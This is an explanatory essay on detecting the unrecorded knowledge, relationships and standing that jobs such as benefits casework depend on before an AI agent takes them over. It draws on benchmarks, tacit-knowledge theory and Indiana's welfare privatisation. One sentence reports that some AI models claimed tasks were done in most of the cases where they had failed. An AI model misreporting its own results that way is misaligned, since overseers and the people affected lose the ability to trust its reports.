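# Detecting what unrecorded knowledge a job depends on before an AI agent takes it over

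## Jobs, records and the AI agents that take them over

Unrecorded knowledge in office work is knowledge that someone uses to do a job but that isn't in any file their successor can read. For example, an employee may know that a client ignores letters, or that the office stopped following a rule in its own manual years ago. Organisations lose some of this knowledge whenever an experienced employee leaves, and a human successor usually rebuilds it over months of asking around. An AI agent starts from the files. If the job also depends on unrecorded knowledge, results get worse, perhaps for some time before anyone notices. An organisation therefore has good reason to find out beforehand what its files leave out. It can interview the staff, watch them work, or test the agent on old cases.

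The *incumbent* is the person who does the job now. A *record* is anything written or stored that the agent will be able to read, such as forms, case notes, manuals, emails and database entries. Writing that the agent can't read, such as a notebook in the incumbent's desk or a shared mailbox the agent has no permission to open, is not a record.

### What an office agent can read and do

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out work over many steps by reading files, using software and exchanging messages. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes two parts. An AI model decides what to do next. A program called the harness gathers the instructions and relevant files, passes them to the model, carries out the step the model proposes, such as opening a spreadsheet or sending an email, and returns the result for the next decision. The model has a great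 deal of general knowledge from its training, but what it knows about a particular office has to come through the harness, from stored material it has permission to read or from people who answer its messages.

The large vendors all offer agents for ordinary office work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the company's agent connects to email, calendars, shared drives, chat and customer databases, and produces documents, spreadsheets and slides. It can work on a project for hours, and it can start by itself on a schedule or in response to an event. On a desktop computer it can also click and type in installed programs, which matters in offices with older systems that it can't use any other way. Users decide when it must ask for approval, and administrators decide which company data it can use. Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes Copilot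 Cowork open to everyone* that Microsoft's equivalent, Copilot Cowork, became generally available in June 2026. Google followed in October with an agent that works across its own applications, Slack and Microsoft 365. Sood (2026) noted in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that businesses can give Google's agent its own identity and email address, though at launch only enterprise customers in a private preview could use the agent. An agent with its own address can receive the messages that clients and other offices used to send to the person who held the job.

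Agents have improved a good deal at this work within the year. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, places an agent in a small simulated company and gives it one request. In a sample task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database holds three companies with nearly the same name, the exchange-rate sheet contains an outdated row, the rule on whom to notify is in an old email, and an urgent support case is open under the parent company's account. The agent cannot ask anyone questions. Only the final state of the data counts, and one wrong entry fails the task. When Shepard and Salimans (2026) introduced the test in *AutomationBench* in April, the best models scored below 10%. By November, the score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed that model at 51.4%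 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

Many of the remaining failures are probably near misses. In *AutomationBench-AA*, a separate run of the test by Artificial Analysis, the best models completed 94% of the objectives that make up the tasks. Results also vary by field. On Zapier's leaderboard, the top model for each field gets 68% of tasks wholly right in marketing and in operations, but only 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources, the two fields that look most like casework. An agent with these scores should not yet handle people's benefits unsupervised. But scores have risen so fast that anyone planning a handover for next year should assume the agent will read the files competently, and should focus on what is missing from them.

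### One task or the whole role

Most uses of AI in offices so far automate individual tasks. A *role* is all the work that the holder of one post does in an organisation, including work that the job description omits. Handing over a role involves more than automating a larger number of tasks.

In a pilot in Riverside County, California, Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed an agent that fills in online benefit applications while a caseworker sits with the client. According to Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers*, the agent first lists questions about the information it expects to need. It pauses later if it finds missing information that it should not guess, such as the client's income. The caseworker can stop the agent or take over at any point. Before submission, she reviews every field, with a label showing where each entry came from. She is responsible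 for the agent's mistakes, although the client bears their consequences.

Each of those questions lets the caseworker add her own knowledge to the application. She can do this even if nobody has written that knowledge down or realised that the form depends on it. An agent that takes over her role must answer from the file, ask the client, or pass the question to somebody who may know less than she did.

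Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibility that continues through later events. An application form is finished once someone submits it, but a caseload is never finished, because clients change jobs, employers reply late and appeals reopen old decisions.

Job titles are a poor guide to how much of a post an agent could do. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight AI models estimate what share of each task current AI could perform. Differences among tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in those estimates, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0%. A typical post therefore mixes work that AI does well with work that it does badly, and the mix may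 differ between two posts with the same title. Because the tasks came from adverts, any work that an advert leaves out received no score.

Tasks also cannot always be separated cleanly. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job as two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks are easy to separate, AI takes over some of the work and the job narrows. If they are not, AI improves the work but the person stays. The paper is about employment and pay, but the idea also applies to handovers. For example, a caseworker who makes reminder calls may learn things on them that she later uses in deciding cases. A list of her tasks would not show this connection, so the calls could look like a separate task that an agent could replace by sending reminders.

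### Three jobs and what they leave on file

A benefits caseworker decides whether people qualify for public assistance such as food aid or help with rent. She takes applications, interviews clients, checks their income and household against payslips, bank statements and government databases, applies the rules and sends out the decision. Clients must renew at fixed intervals by proving that they still qualify. The case file contains the application form, copies of the proofs, the calculation, the decision letter and dated notes. Supervisors, auditors and appeal judges may read those notes later, so she writes them to justify the decision. She is much less likely to note why she waited four days before closing a case, or whom she called first.

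American states already use AI for this kind of work, including processing unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that analyses cases in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, and flags possible problems. The states have a financial motive, because most of those with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national error rate, which includes both underpayments and overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Flagging doubtful cases is only one task among many, and having an agent run a caseload would be a large further step.

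A records clerk looks after the files of a court, a hospital or a land registry. He checks that incoming documents are complete, indexes them under the right person or matter, finds them again when someone asks, and destroys them when the law allows. His work leaves index entries, a register of what came in and when, and a log of requests. The job may be harder to hand over than one would expect of work whose whole product is records. The log shows that he found a missing deed, but usually not where he looked after the index turned up nothing.

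A liaison officer keeps two organisations working together, for example a hospital and the council department that must arrange home care before a patient can leave. She spends much of her day on calls and in meetings. She writes minutes, emails, a list of contacts and perhaps a summary of what the two sides have agreed. The contact list includes a name and number for the council, but it probably does not show that this person will find a carer at short notice for her and for hardly anyone else.

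People in all of these jobs write mainly for readers who already know the office, and for purposes such as audit rather than teaching newcomers. Written procedures also fail to settle some cases, called *exceptions*, such as a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent when the manual provides only for children with one address. Somebody still has to decide these cases, and the file often holds the decision without the reasoning.

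### What the agent inherits

An AI agent that takes over a job inherits its written records. Whether these are enough depends on the job's organisational difficulty, which has little to do with how hard the work looks. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the difficulty of obtaining the information and the authority to act that a task requires, and distinguishes it from technical difficulty, which is the difficulty of doing the task once both are in hand. In the paper's example, a human resources employee has to establish service dates for a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and several former employees, and some of these sources may contradict each other.

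Tests of AI agents mostly remove that second difficulty. Barres and colleagues write that in a typical test, "whatever is not in the prompt is either retrievable or irrelevant." This is true of the Meridian task. It contains many traps, but every fact the agent needs is somewhere in the simulated company's data, because otherwise a program could not mark the result.

A product demonstration usually resembles the test. Whoever picks the cases will naturally choose ones with complete files, because gaps would make the demonstration confusing. If the agent decides them all correctly, the audience learns that it can read a file and apply a rule, but learns almost nothing about cases in which the incumbent relied on something else, because none were shown. The audience also can't rely on the agent's own account of how it did. In one analysis that Zapier cites, of tasks where the right answer was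 on file, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 reported the task done in 84% of its failures, and Google's Gemini did so in 91%.

### An invented example: 400 renewals a month

The following caseload is invented. A caseworker handles 400 benefit renewals a month, and they divide according to what the right decision turns on.

| What the decision turns on | Renewals a month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the file | 340 | 85% |
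| A fact that only she knows | 48 | 12% |
| An outside contact who will act on her word | 12 | 3% |

One of the 48 concerns a man who packs fruit. The manual requires staff to close the case if no recent payslips arrive by the fifteenth of the month. His employer issues payslips late at harvest every year. The caseworker knows this and leaves the case open, and the payslips arrive ten days later. The file afterwards contains a renewal form, some payslips with a late date stamp and an approval. An agent that had only the manual and the file on the fifteenth would close the case, and the man would lose his benefit although he still qualified for it. The written procedure clearly covers his case, so it is not an exception, but the outcome it prescribes is wrong.

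One of the 12 is a woman whose landlord refuses to confirm her rent in writing. When the caseworker rings a housing officer at the council, the officer looks up the figure the same afternoon, because the two have dealt with each other for nine years. The note on file reads "rent confirmed by phone". Even if the agent also had the officer's name and number, its request might join the ordinary queue, where an answer takes a month and would arrive after the renewal deadline.

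So 60 renewals a month depend on something outside the record. An agent working from the file alone would sometimes decide these correctly by luck. Even if it got all 60 wrong, it would decide 85% of the caseload correctly, and it would score 100% in a demonstration that used only complete files. Choosing cases at random helps only to a limited extent, because a random 20 of the month's 400 renewals would include three of the 60 on average, and more than half the time would include none of the 12.

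## Kinds of unrecorded knowledge

The 60 renewals that depend on something outside the file depend on different kinds of things. The caseworker could explain the fruit packer's late payslips to a successor in one sentence. She could also pass on the housing officer's name, but not the officer's readiness to act on her word. An organisation has to deal with these gaps in different ways, so this section separates five things that can be missing from the record.

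### Five things a file can lack

*Unwritten facts* are facts that somebody could easily record but nobody has. Examples include the harvest payslips and an office scanner that drops the last page of long documents. The person who knows the fact has never needed it in writing, and she may not have realized that others don't know it.

*Withheld facts* are facts that people keep off the record on purpose. A client may say in confidence that she has left a violent husband, and ask the caseworker to keep her new address out of a file her husband might see. A manager may know that staff skipped a required check during a backlog, and prefer not to say so in an email that a court could read. Two clerks in different offices may have an unrecorded arrangement to pull files for each other ahead of the queue.

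*Trained recognition* is the ability, built through practice, to notice what matters in a case. An experienced caseworker can hear that a caller is frightened even when the caller insists that everything is fine. If asked how she knows, she may mention long pauses or a voice in the background, but that list would not enable a beginner to hear the fear. This is *tacit knowledge*, which its holder cannot fully put into words.

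*Relational knowledge* is knowing how particular people behave, what they need and whom to approach. It overlaps with the other kinds because it is defined by what the knowledge is about, not by why it is missing. A fact about a client, for example, can be unwritten, withheld or hard to express. Relational knowledge deserves a separate heading because people change, move away and take offence, and because they have a stake in what an office stores about them.

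*Standing* is the trust that leads others to act on a particular person's word. It isn't knowledge, but it is lost when that person leaves. It also differs from relational knowledge. If a successor knew everything the incumbent knows and the housing officer still put the successor's request in the ordinary queue, the successor would be missing the incumbent's standing.

One example from science is a survey described in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that radically criticised their field's standard detectors. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one respondent praised the text, equations and figures. The physicists still chose not to study it. Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, and better writing would probably not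 have overcome those reasons.

| Kind | Can someone write it down? | Will asking produce it? | Does doing the job restore it? | Should it go on file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten fact | Yes, usually in a sentence | Yes, if somebody thinks of the question | Usually, often after a mistake | Yes, nearly always |
| Withheld fact | Yes | Only if the holder trusts the person asking | Sometimes, if people confide again | Depends on whom the silence protects |
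| Trained recognition | Partly; examples work better than rules | Partly | Yes, after many cases with feedback | Cues and examples, but not as a complete test |
| Relational knowledge | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, over months of dealing with the same people | What the next person needs in order to act, without gossip |
| Standing | No; a note can only state that it exists | Asking reveals it but does not transfer it | Only if others come to trust the successor | A note of who acts for whom, and in which cases |

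The last two columns are hard to separate for an AI agent. A caseworker can remember something learned on the job without writing it down. To use the same fact next month, an agent generally has to store it in a record that other people may be able to open, so it has no real equivalent of keeping a confidence in one's head.

### Polanyi, Collins and the word "tacit"

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out an acquaintance in a large crowd, but they cannot describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it. Picking the right person shows that they know something they cannot turn into instructions.

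Polanyi's claim fits trained recognition well, but it does not fit what the caseworker knows about the fruit packer's payslips, which the caseworker could explain to anyone who asked. When managers call everything an experienced colleague knows "tacit", they make much of it sound harder to recover than it is.

Collins set out to separate these cases. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

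- **Relational** tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge consists of things human bodies can do but their owners cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists could in principle work out the description.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge consists of judgments that depend on the life of a society or group, and nobody can yet see how to spell these out.

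A master baker's work involves more than one kind of unrecorded knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins grants that machines can do much of what the baker does. But he argues that deciding how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable is a collective judgment that machines cannot take over.

The relational kind is the simplest, and Collins says he had to separate it out before he could distinguish the others. It is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or the person who knows does not realise what the other person needs to hear. His first paper, published in 1974, was about scientists learning to build a new type of laser, and he now thinks much of their tacit knowledge was relational. They still had to get it through contact with people who already had it.

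Collins adds that the three kinds feel the same to the person who has them, and mostly occur together. So when an incumbent says "you just know", she may be describing something she could explain. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives some evidence for this from medicine. He and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them using the recording as a prompt. Most of the comments concerned things that people had simply not noticed at the time. Several patients recognised features of their own way of communicating for the first time. This suggests that much of what seems like instinct becomes easy to describe once someone points to the moment it was used, though the study probably undercounts knowledge that people can't put into words, because an interview can only collect what they manage to say.

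Collins uses "relational" for anything people could tell each other but don't, whatever the subject, whereas in the table it means knowledge of particular people. Knowing about the faulty scanner is relational in Collins's sense, although it isn't knowledge about a person. Sensing when a particular consultant is about to lose patience is relational in the table's sense, but Collins would probably count part of it as somatic or collective. His category also includes both unwritten and withheld facts. These need to be separated for a handover, because a friendly question may be enough to obtain an unwritten fact but will often fail to obtain a withheld one.

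Collins's category of collective tacit knowledge is controversial. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins bases a claim about collective facts on evidence that involves only people interacting. The dispute probably matters less for a handover than for philosophy, because newcomers pick up an office's sense of a reasonable excuse by working among people who have it, whether that sense belongs to the group or to its individual members.

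### Good reasons for bad records

Offices leave some facts unwritten even though they are easy to record. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel rejected carelessness as the explanation in a 1967 essay on the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000) is a German translation of that essay, and its title refers to "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records.

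Garfinkel's team wanted to know how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. The team had full access to the files, and the sociology graduates who coded them were allowed to draw inferences. Across 661 cases, the coders found the patient's sex in almost all and the age in 91%, but could read off the occupation in only 39%. They found no reason for turning an applicant away in about a fifth of cases, and no record of who was responsible for the intake conference in half. The team gave up on income, work history and the number of missed appointments.

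Some of the gaps arose because the information took too much staff time to collect. A nurse can record a patient's sex and rough age at a glance, while a work history takes a long conversation, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will be useful. But Garfinkel thought that a larger budget would not have solved the problem. Staff ranked paperwork below treating patients. They also could not predict who would later use a file to check up on them, so writing candidly could harm their careers. Standard forms added to the problem, because a clinician who knew that neither "yes" nor "no" was true of a patient had to distort the case to fill in the form properly.

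Garfinkel's main explanation is that the staff kept the file so that, if anyone questioned the treatment, they could show that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. He contrasts this with a record of instalment payments, which everyone who knows the terms can read the same way. The clinic's notes were more like remarks in a conversation between people who already know what it is about. A clinician handling the case could follow them easily, but a researcher found them useless as a source of statistics.

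An AI agent reading a benefits file is in much the same position as Garfinkel's coders, because however well it reads, it was not present for the work the file describes. The note "rent confirmed by phone" would satisfy an auditor but would not help a successor check the rent again next year. Garfinkel studied one clinic with 1960s paperwork, so his percentages are weak evidence about a modern office. Software can now refuse to save a form with an empty field, which fills the gaps but also gives staff more occasions to enter something that looks complete but is wrong.

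Later research adds more ordinary reasons why employees don't share what they know. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for AI agents that exchange their users' knowledge, reviews studies of the problem and attributes it mostly to employees not knowing who would benefit, having nothing to prompt them, or being too busy. Some employees hide knowledge from colleagues, for reasons that include competition, a feeling of ownership and hostile treatment. Monitoring staff more closely may not help. In a study of military officers that *Hivemind* cites, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, though a more recent study found more sharing where the monitoring was meant to develop staff.

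Some withheld facts should stay off the file even when an agent is about to take over, depending on whom the silence protects. Silence protects the client who left her husband, and the next person on her case needs to be told only to send nothing to the old address, not why. Silence about the skipped check protects the office from scrutiny, so management should settle the matter openly before a handover. Informal favours fall somewhere between, since two clerks who help each other may be making both offices work better or may be pushing other people's requests down the queue.

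### A notebook, an ignored rule and a favour

Real examples rarely fall under one heading. Suppose a records clerk keeps a notebook in his desk, where the agent cannot read it. One page lists the true locations of misfiled deeds. These count as unwritten facts because they are missing from the record, and scanning the page would add them. Another page names the solicitors who lose their tempers, and he would not want them to read it. A third has initials and ticks that only he understands. Scanning the whole notebook into a shared folder would expose the page about the solicitors and preserve the ticks without their meaning, so somebody has to go through it with him entry by entry.

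Such private notes can be central to a job. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes nurses' administrative documents, most of which enter the patient's medical record, from their clinical documents, most of which do not. The nurses found the clinical documents more useful in their work.

A rule that everyone ignores is harder to classify. Suppose the manual requires an original tenancy agreement, but the office has accepted photographs for years. Garfinkel regarded practices like this, known to everybody and contrary to the official procedure, as inevitable in a clinic. If the head of the office would confirm the practice in an email, it is unwritten, and the email solves the problem. If she would not, it is withheld, and she has to choose between changing the rule and enforcing it, because an agent that has only the manual will probably start demanding originals.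 Even written permission to accept photographs would omit the trained recognition that experienced staff use when they ask for the original because a photograph looks wrong to them.

Some jobs also depend on favours. For example, a hospital liaison officer can get a man at the council to arrange home care late on a Friday. This depends partly on relational knowledge, because she knows that he can do it, that the duty line can't, and that he needs the discharge time before noon. It also depends on a withheld fact. She once kept a patient in for an extra night when his carer fell ill, and the council man feels that he owes her, but neither of them would log it. The rest depends on her standing with him. He believes her when she says that a patient is safe to go home, because she has been right before.

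A good handover note could record the name, the noon deadline and even the debt, although an agent that mentioned the debt in an email would probably embarrass him. The note could not make him believe the agent. Her absences can help show how much of his trust is personal. If he does the same for her deputy when she is on leave, his trust is at least partly in her position, and a successor might inherit some of it. He may not know whether he would trust software until he has to deal with it.

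### Tacit does not mean unlearnable

Trained recognition may be among the easiest kinds of knowledge to pass on to an AI if there are enough examples, even though it has looked like the hardest to pass on so far.

The older view was more pessimistic. In the 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor coined the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" for the fact that people cannot write out the procedure for many things they do well. Conventional programming needs the full procedure, so those tasks resisted automation, while computers took over routine work that could be written as instructions. Autor used this to explain why employment had shrunk in middle-income office and production jobs and grown at both ends of the pay scale.

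Machine learning systems work out patterns from examples, so nobody has to write down a procedure. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol four games to one after learning from large amounts of data on earlier matches. Collins, long a critic of AI, has changed his position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he recalls that the programmers of the 1980s interviewed experts and coded their answers as rules, which left out what the experts could not say. He accepts that language models undergo something "much closer to human socialisation" because they learn from the language people use with each other.

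The best-known evidence from office work is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which first circulated in 2023. The literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises that version. A company gave customer support staff an AI assistant, and the study covered 5,179 of them. Productivity rose, customers' mood improved and fewer staff left. Newer and less skilled workers benefited most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. The text of the conversations also suggested that the AI's recommendations led less skilled staff to communicate more like skilled ones. One would expect this if the assistant had picked up the best workers' habits and passed them on, including habits those workers might never have managed to explain.

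*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found a similar pattern. Staff who received AI suggestions identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings. Rated service quality improved more among those who had performed worse beforehand. This result is weaker evidence about tacit skill, because those staff could also benefit from an assistant that only writes clear and polite answers. In both studies, a person remained in the conversation and could supply whatever the AI lacked.

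These findings answer Autor's pessimism about trained recognition fairly well, but they don't carry over to the rest of the table. An AI system can learn how to calm an angry customer because thousands of conversations contain angry customers, and what works on one tends to work on another. Conversations from elsewhere won't show that this employer issues payslips late at harvest, or that this housing officer will look up a rent the same afternoon. An AI system might learn from its training data that seasonal employers are often late with paperwork. That could lead it to ask a sensible question, but it wouldn't be enough to show that this man's case should stay open.

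The files sometimes contain such particulars. If the fruit packer's payslips have carried late date stamps for five years running, a careful agent could spot the pattern. But other particulars leave no trace, and these are common wherever people settle things by talking. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists build up much of their tacit knowledge in conversation within closed groups of experts, which language models do not or cannot currently join. Staff in a benefits office also learn from conversations that an agent isn't part of. A more capable model would not solve this, because it would still lack access to those conversations. Lack of access also limits trained recognition. An agent that could recognise fear in a voice won't notice it if it receives only a typed note of the call.

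Access may improve as staff do more of their work with AI assistants, because they explain things to the assistant that they would never have put in a file. Sundaresan proposes letting one employee's assistant draw on what another's has stored this way. He has built a prototype but has not measured whether organisations benefit. He expects such stores to approximate only what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could have told each other anyway. The caseworker's assistant might well end up with the housing officer's name and a history of their calls, but the officer would still have to decide whether to do the same for an agent.

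## What it means for a job to depend on unrecorded knowledge

Experienced staff know a great deal that makes no difference to their results. The caseworker with 400 renewals a month may know that one client breeds canaries. That isn't on file, but a successor who never learned it would decide the case just as well. What the caseworker knows about the fruit packer's payslips does matter, because his case goes wrong without it. The number of things only the incumbent knows therefore doesn't show how much the job depends on them. Even a job with few such facts may be unsafe to hand over, since a single fact may determine the outcome of dozens of cases.

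*Dependence* is the loss in results when someone does the job without the unrecorded knowledge and everything else stays the same.

### Putting a number on dependence

To calculate dependence, an office first sorts its cases into types. For each type, *n* is the number of cases a month, *p* is the share that come out right with the knowledge, *q* is the share that come out right without it, and *h* is the harm that one wrong decision does. Dependence is the sum, over all the types, of

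*n* × *h* × (*p* − *q*)

If every mistake does the same harm, setting *h* to 1 makes the sum the number of extra wrong decisions a month. The caseload and the success rates below are invented.

| What the decision turns on | Renewals a month | Caseworker right | Agent right | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the file | 340 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| A fact that only she knows | 48 | 95% | 60% | 16.8 |
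| An outside contact who will act on her word | 12 | 90% | 25% | 7.8 |
| All renewals | 400 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 24.6 |

Wrong decisions rise from about 10 a month to 35, and all the extra ones are among the same 60 cases. Overall accuracy still falls by only six percentage points, which a manager might accept in return for a cheaper service.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose that mistakes in the 12 cases often leave a client in rent arrears, and so do ten times as much harm as mistakes in the 48. The added harm is then 16.8 from the 48 cases plus 78 from the 12, or 94.8 in total. The 12 cases account for 82% of it, although they make up 3% of the caseload. The factor of ten is a guess, but the 12 cases account for most of the added harm as long as a mistake in one of them is at least 2.2 times as harmful as a mistake in one of the 48. The total includes the harm from losing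 the caseworker's standing as well as her knowledge.

The table gives the caseworker and the agent the same 98% accuracy on the 340 ordinary cases, to keep everything else equal. A real agent might do better on these cases, since it doesn't get tired or misread a payslip. If it got all 340 right, it would make 6.8 more correct decisions and the overall gap would shrink to 17.8, but dependence would still be 24.6. An office that compared only the totals would therefore underestimate dependence by more than a quarter.

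The office also has to decide what counts as a correct decision. An auditor who checks cases against the manual would mark the caseworker wrong for keeping the fruit packer's case open. If the office instead scores the agent by how often it agrees with her, it will count her mistakes as correct. A better measure is whether people who qualify keep their benefit and people who don't qualify lose it, though finding that out takes longer.

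The harm of a mistake depends partly on how quickly somebody can reverse it. A client who gets her money back within a week loses much less than one who waits months for an appeal. An office can therefore reduce a job's dependence on unrecorded knowledge, without recovering any of that knowledge, by making closed cases easy to reopen.

### The argument that an agent will do worse

The case for expecting worse results from an agent has three premises:

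1. In some cases, the incumbent gets a better result because of something she knows.
2. No record that the agent can read contains it.
3. The agent has no other way to get it.

If all three are true of the same cases, the agent will do worse in those cases than she would have. People can reasonably dispute each of the three claims.

Incumbents may overrate what they know. *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance* (Schiprowski, 2020) cites research by Lechner and Smith in which a statistical program got better results than caseworkers when assigning unemployed people to support schemes. Private knowledge can also be prejudice. Suppose a caseworker "knows" that families from one housing estate lie about who lives with them. This belief is not in any file, but she uses it and it makes her decisions worse. Its term in the sum is therefore negative, and decisions would improve without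 it.

Losing favouritism can also be a benefit. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) mention a caseworker in Indiana who colluded with members of a church congregation to defraud the state of $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. Even honest favours can delay other people's requests.

An office can sometimes tell useful knowledge from prejudice by checking what happened next. The caseworker expects the harvest payslips to arrive late, and every year they do. The office may never test her suspicion about the families this way, because she closes their cases and nobody reviews them.

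The premise that no record contains the knowledge is sometimes false because old files reveal a pattern, as the date stamps on the payslips might. This premise is the easiest to check, because someone can search for the fact using the agent's permissions, which limit the search to what the agent could open.

The weakest premise is probably that the agent cannot get the knowledge any other way, because an agent can ask. The fruit packer, for example, knows that his employer is late every harvest. Some clients also keep their own records. Wisconsin Family Connections Center's *When Your Caseworker Changes* (2026), a handout for foster families, advises them to take notes on calls, meetings and decisions so there is a record when the worker changes.

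Asking also has drawbacks. For *Assessing the moral and fiscal costs and impact of workforce instability* (2026), McFadden, MacLochlainn and colleagues interviewed people who had dealt with children's social workers in Northern Ireland. Young people described telling painful histories again to each new worker, and some stopped engaging because they expected that worker to leave too. Asking won't make the housing officer trust an agent, and the agent has to realise there is something to ask about before the deadline passes. It could learn from its mistakes, as human successors do, but if the 48 cases depend on 48 separate facts, it may have to make a separate mistake to learn each one.

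So the argument can hold for some of the cases in a job and fail for the rest. The best evidence of how much an organisation loses in practice comes from places where the people with the knowledge left or stopped handling their usual cases.

### Indiana's call centres

Until 2007, each welfare caseworker in Indiana had her own list of families, met them face to face and guided them through their applications. The state then hired a group of companies led by IBM to replace most of this with online forms and call centres. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors, so many of the same people still did the work, but they were no longer assigned particular families. They took tasks from a computerised queue, and clients got a different person each time they rang.

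According to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana’s bumpy road to privatization*, the share of food-stamp cases that Indiana wrongly denied or closed rose to just over 13% in the 2008 fiscal year, more than double the year before. IBM blamed an unexpected surge in applications and a shortage of caseworkers. Anne Murphy, who ran the state agency, told legislators she thought many of the errors came from the loss of face-to-face contact. But she did not want to go back to assigning each recipient one caseworker, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch*. The state ended the contract in December 2009 and moved decisions back to local offices.

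Comparing one year with the next is risky here, because a deep recession began in between and many more people needed help. The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted it. Wu and Meyer made a better comparison by using records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare the change in enrolment in those counties with the change in the others. They left out the two most populous counties because they were so unlike the rest. Economists call this design *difference-in-differences*. For example, if enrolment rose by 10% in the counties that kept their caseworkers and fell by 5% in the counties that lost them, the estimated effect of the new system would be a reduction of roughly 15%.

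The method assumes that both groups of counties would have followed the same path without the change, and Wu and Meyer give good reasons to believe this. Food-stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which the contractors did not handle, showed no significant effect.

One year after a county switched, enrolment was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash aid and 4% lower for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, than it would otherwise have been. Cash-aid recipients had to prove every six months that they still qualified, while Medicaid recipients usually did so once a year. The differences between programmes were much the same among people who had been receiving all three benefits, so they probably came from the paperwork rather than from who was in each programme. In a job like this, missing help can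 do damage at each renewal. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

Some of the people who disappeared from the rolls probably never qualified, since overpayments of food stamps in Indiana fell sharply after 2008, so these percentages are not error rates. The new system also discouraged better-off people from applying, but at renewal, the people who dropped out in the affected counties tended to be needier than those who dropped out elsewhere.

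The percentages also don't measure lost knowledge, because too much else changed at the same time. Clients had to resubmit documents that the old offices had held on paper, and by early 2009 the contractors had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Staff treated errors on forms as a refusal to cooperate, and sometimes rejected applications early to make their processing times look better. A county got all of these changes or none of them, so comparing counties can only show their combined effect. To isolate the effect of losing knowledge, Wu and Meyer would have needed some counties that took families away from their caseworkers but kept the old paperwork and still answered the phone.

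Individual stories from Indiana are just as hard to interpret. A woman of 80 lost $97 a month in Medicaid support because she did not ring an eligibility line on a day when she was in hospital with heart failure. A caseworker who knew her might have checked on her before stopping the payments, but a stranger might have done the same if their instructions required it. In a case from the state's lawsuit against IBM, a woman with terminal cancer missed an interview because she was in hospital. She rang the call centre to explain and still lost her benefits, so better records of her situation would not have helped her.

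An AI agent could answer every call and is unlikely to lose documents, so a handover today could avoid most of what went wrong in Indiana. But it could still be hard to reverse. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*, officials admitted in 2009 they had no fallback plan, and the caseworkers they would have needed already worked for the contractors.

### When only the worker changes

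In child welfare, caseworkers leave often while the rules and offices stay the same, which should make it easier to see what is lost when they go. *Review of Turnover in Milwaukee County Private Agency Child Welfare* (Flower, McDonald and Sumski, 2005) reported a widely quoted result that 74.5% of children with one caseworker reached a permanent home, compared with 17.5% of those with two and 0.1% of those with six or seven.

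These figures probably don't mean what they appear to mean, because all 679 children in the sample had already left care. The percentages look like shares of those children (one child out of 679 is 0.1%), about three-quarters of whom had only ever had one worker. A child who goes home after two months has little time to be given a second worker, so the same pattern could appear even if changes of worker did no harm. Long stays may also explain part of a similar correlation from Nebraska, which *The Impact of Turnover on Families Involved in Child Welfare* (2024) summarises.

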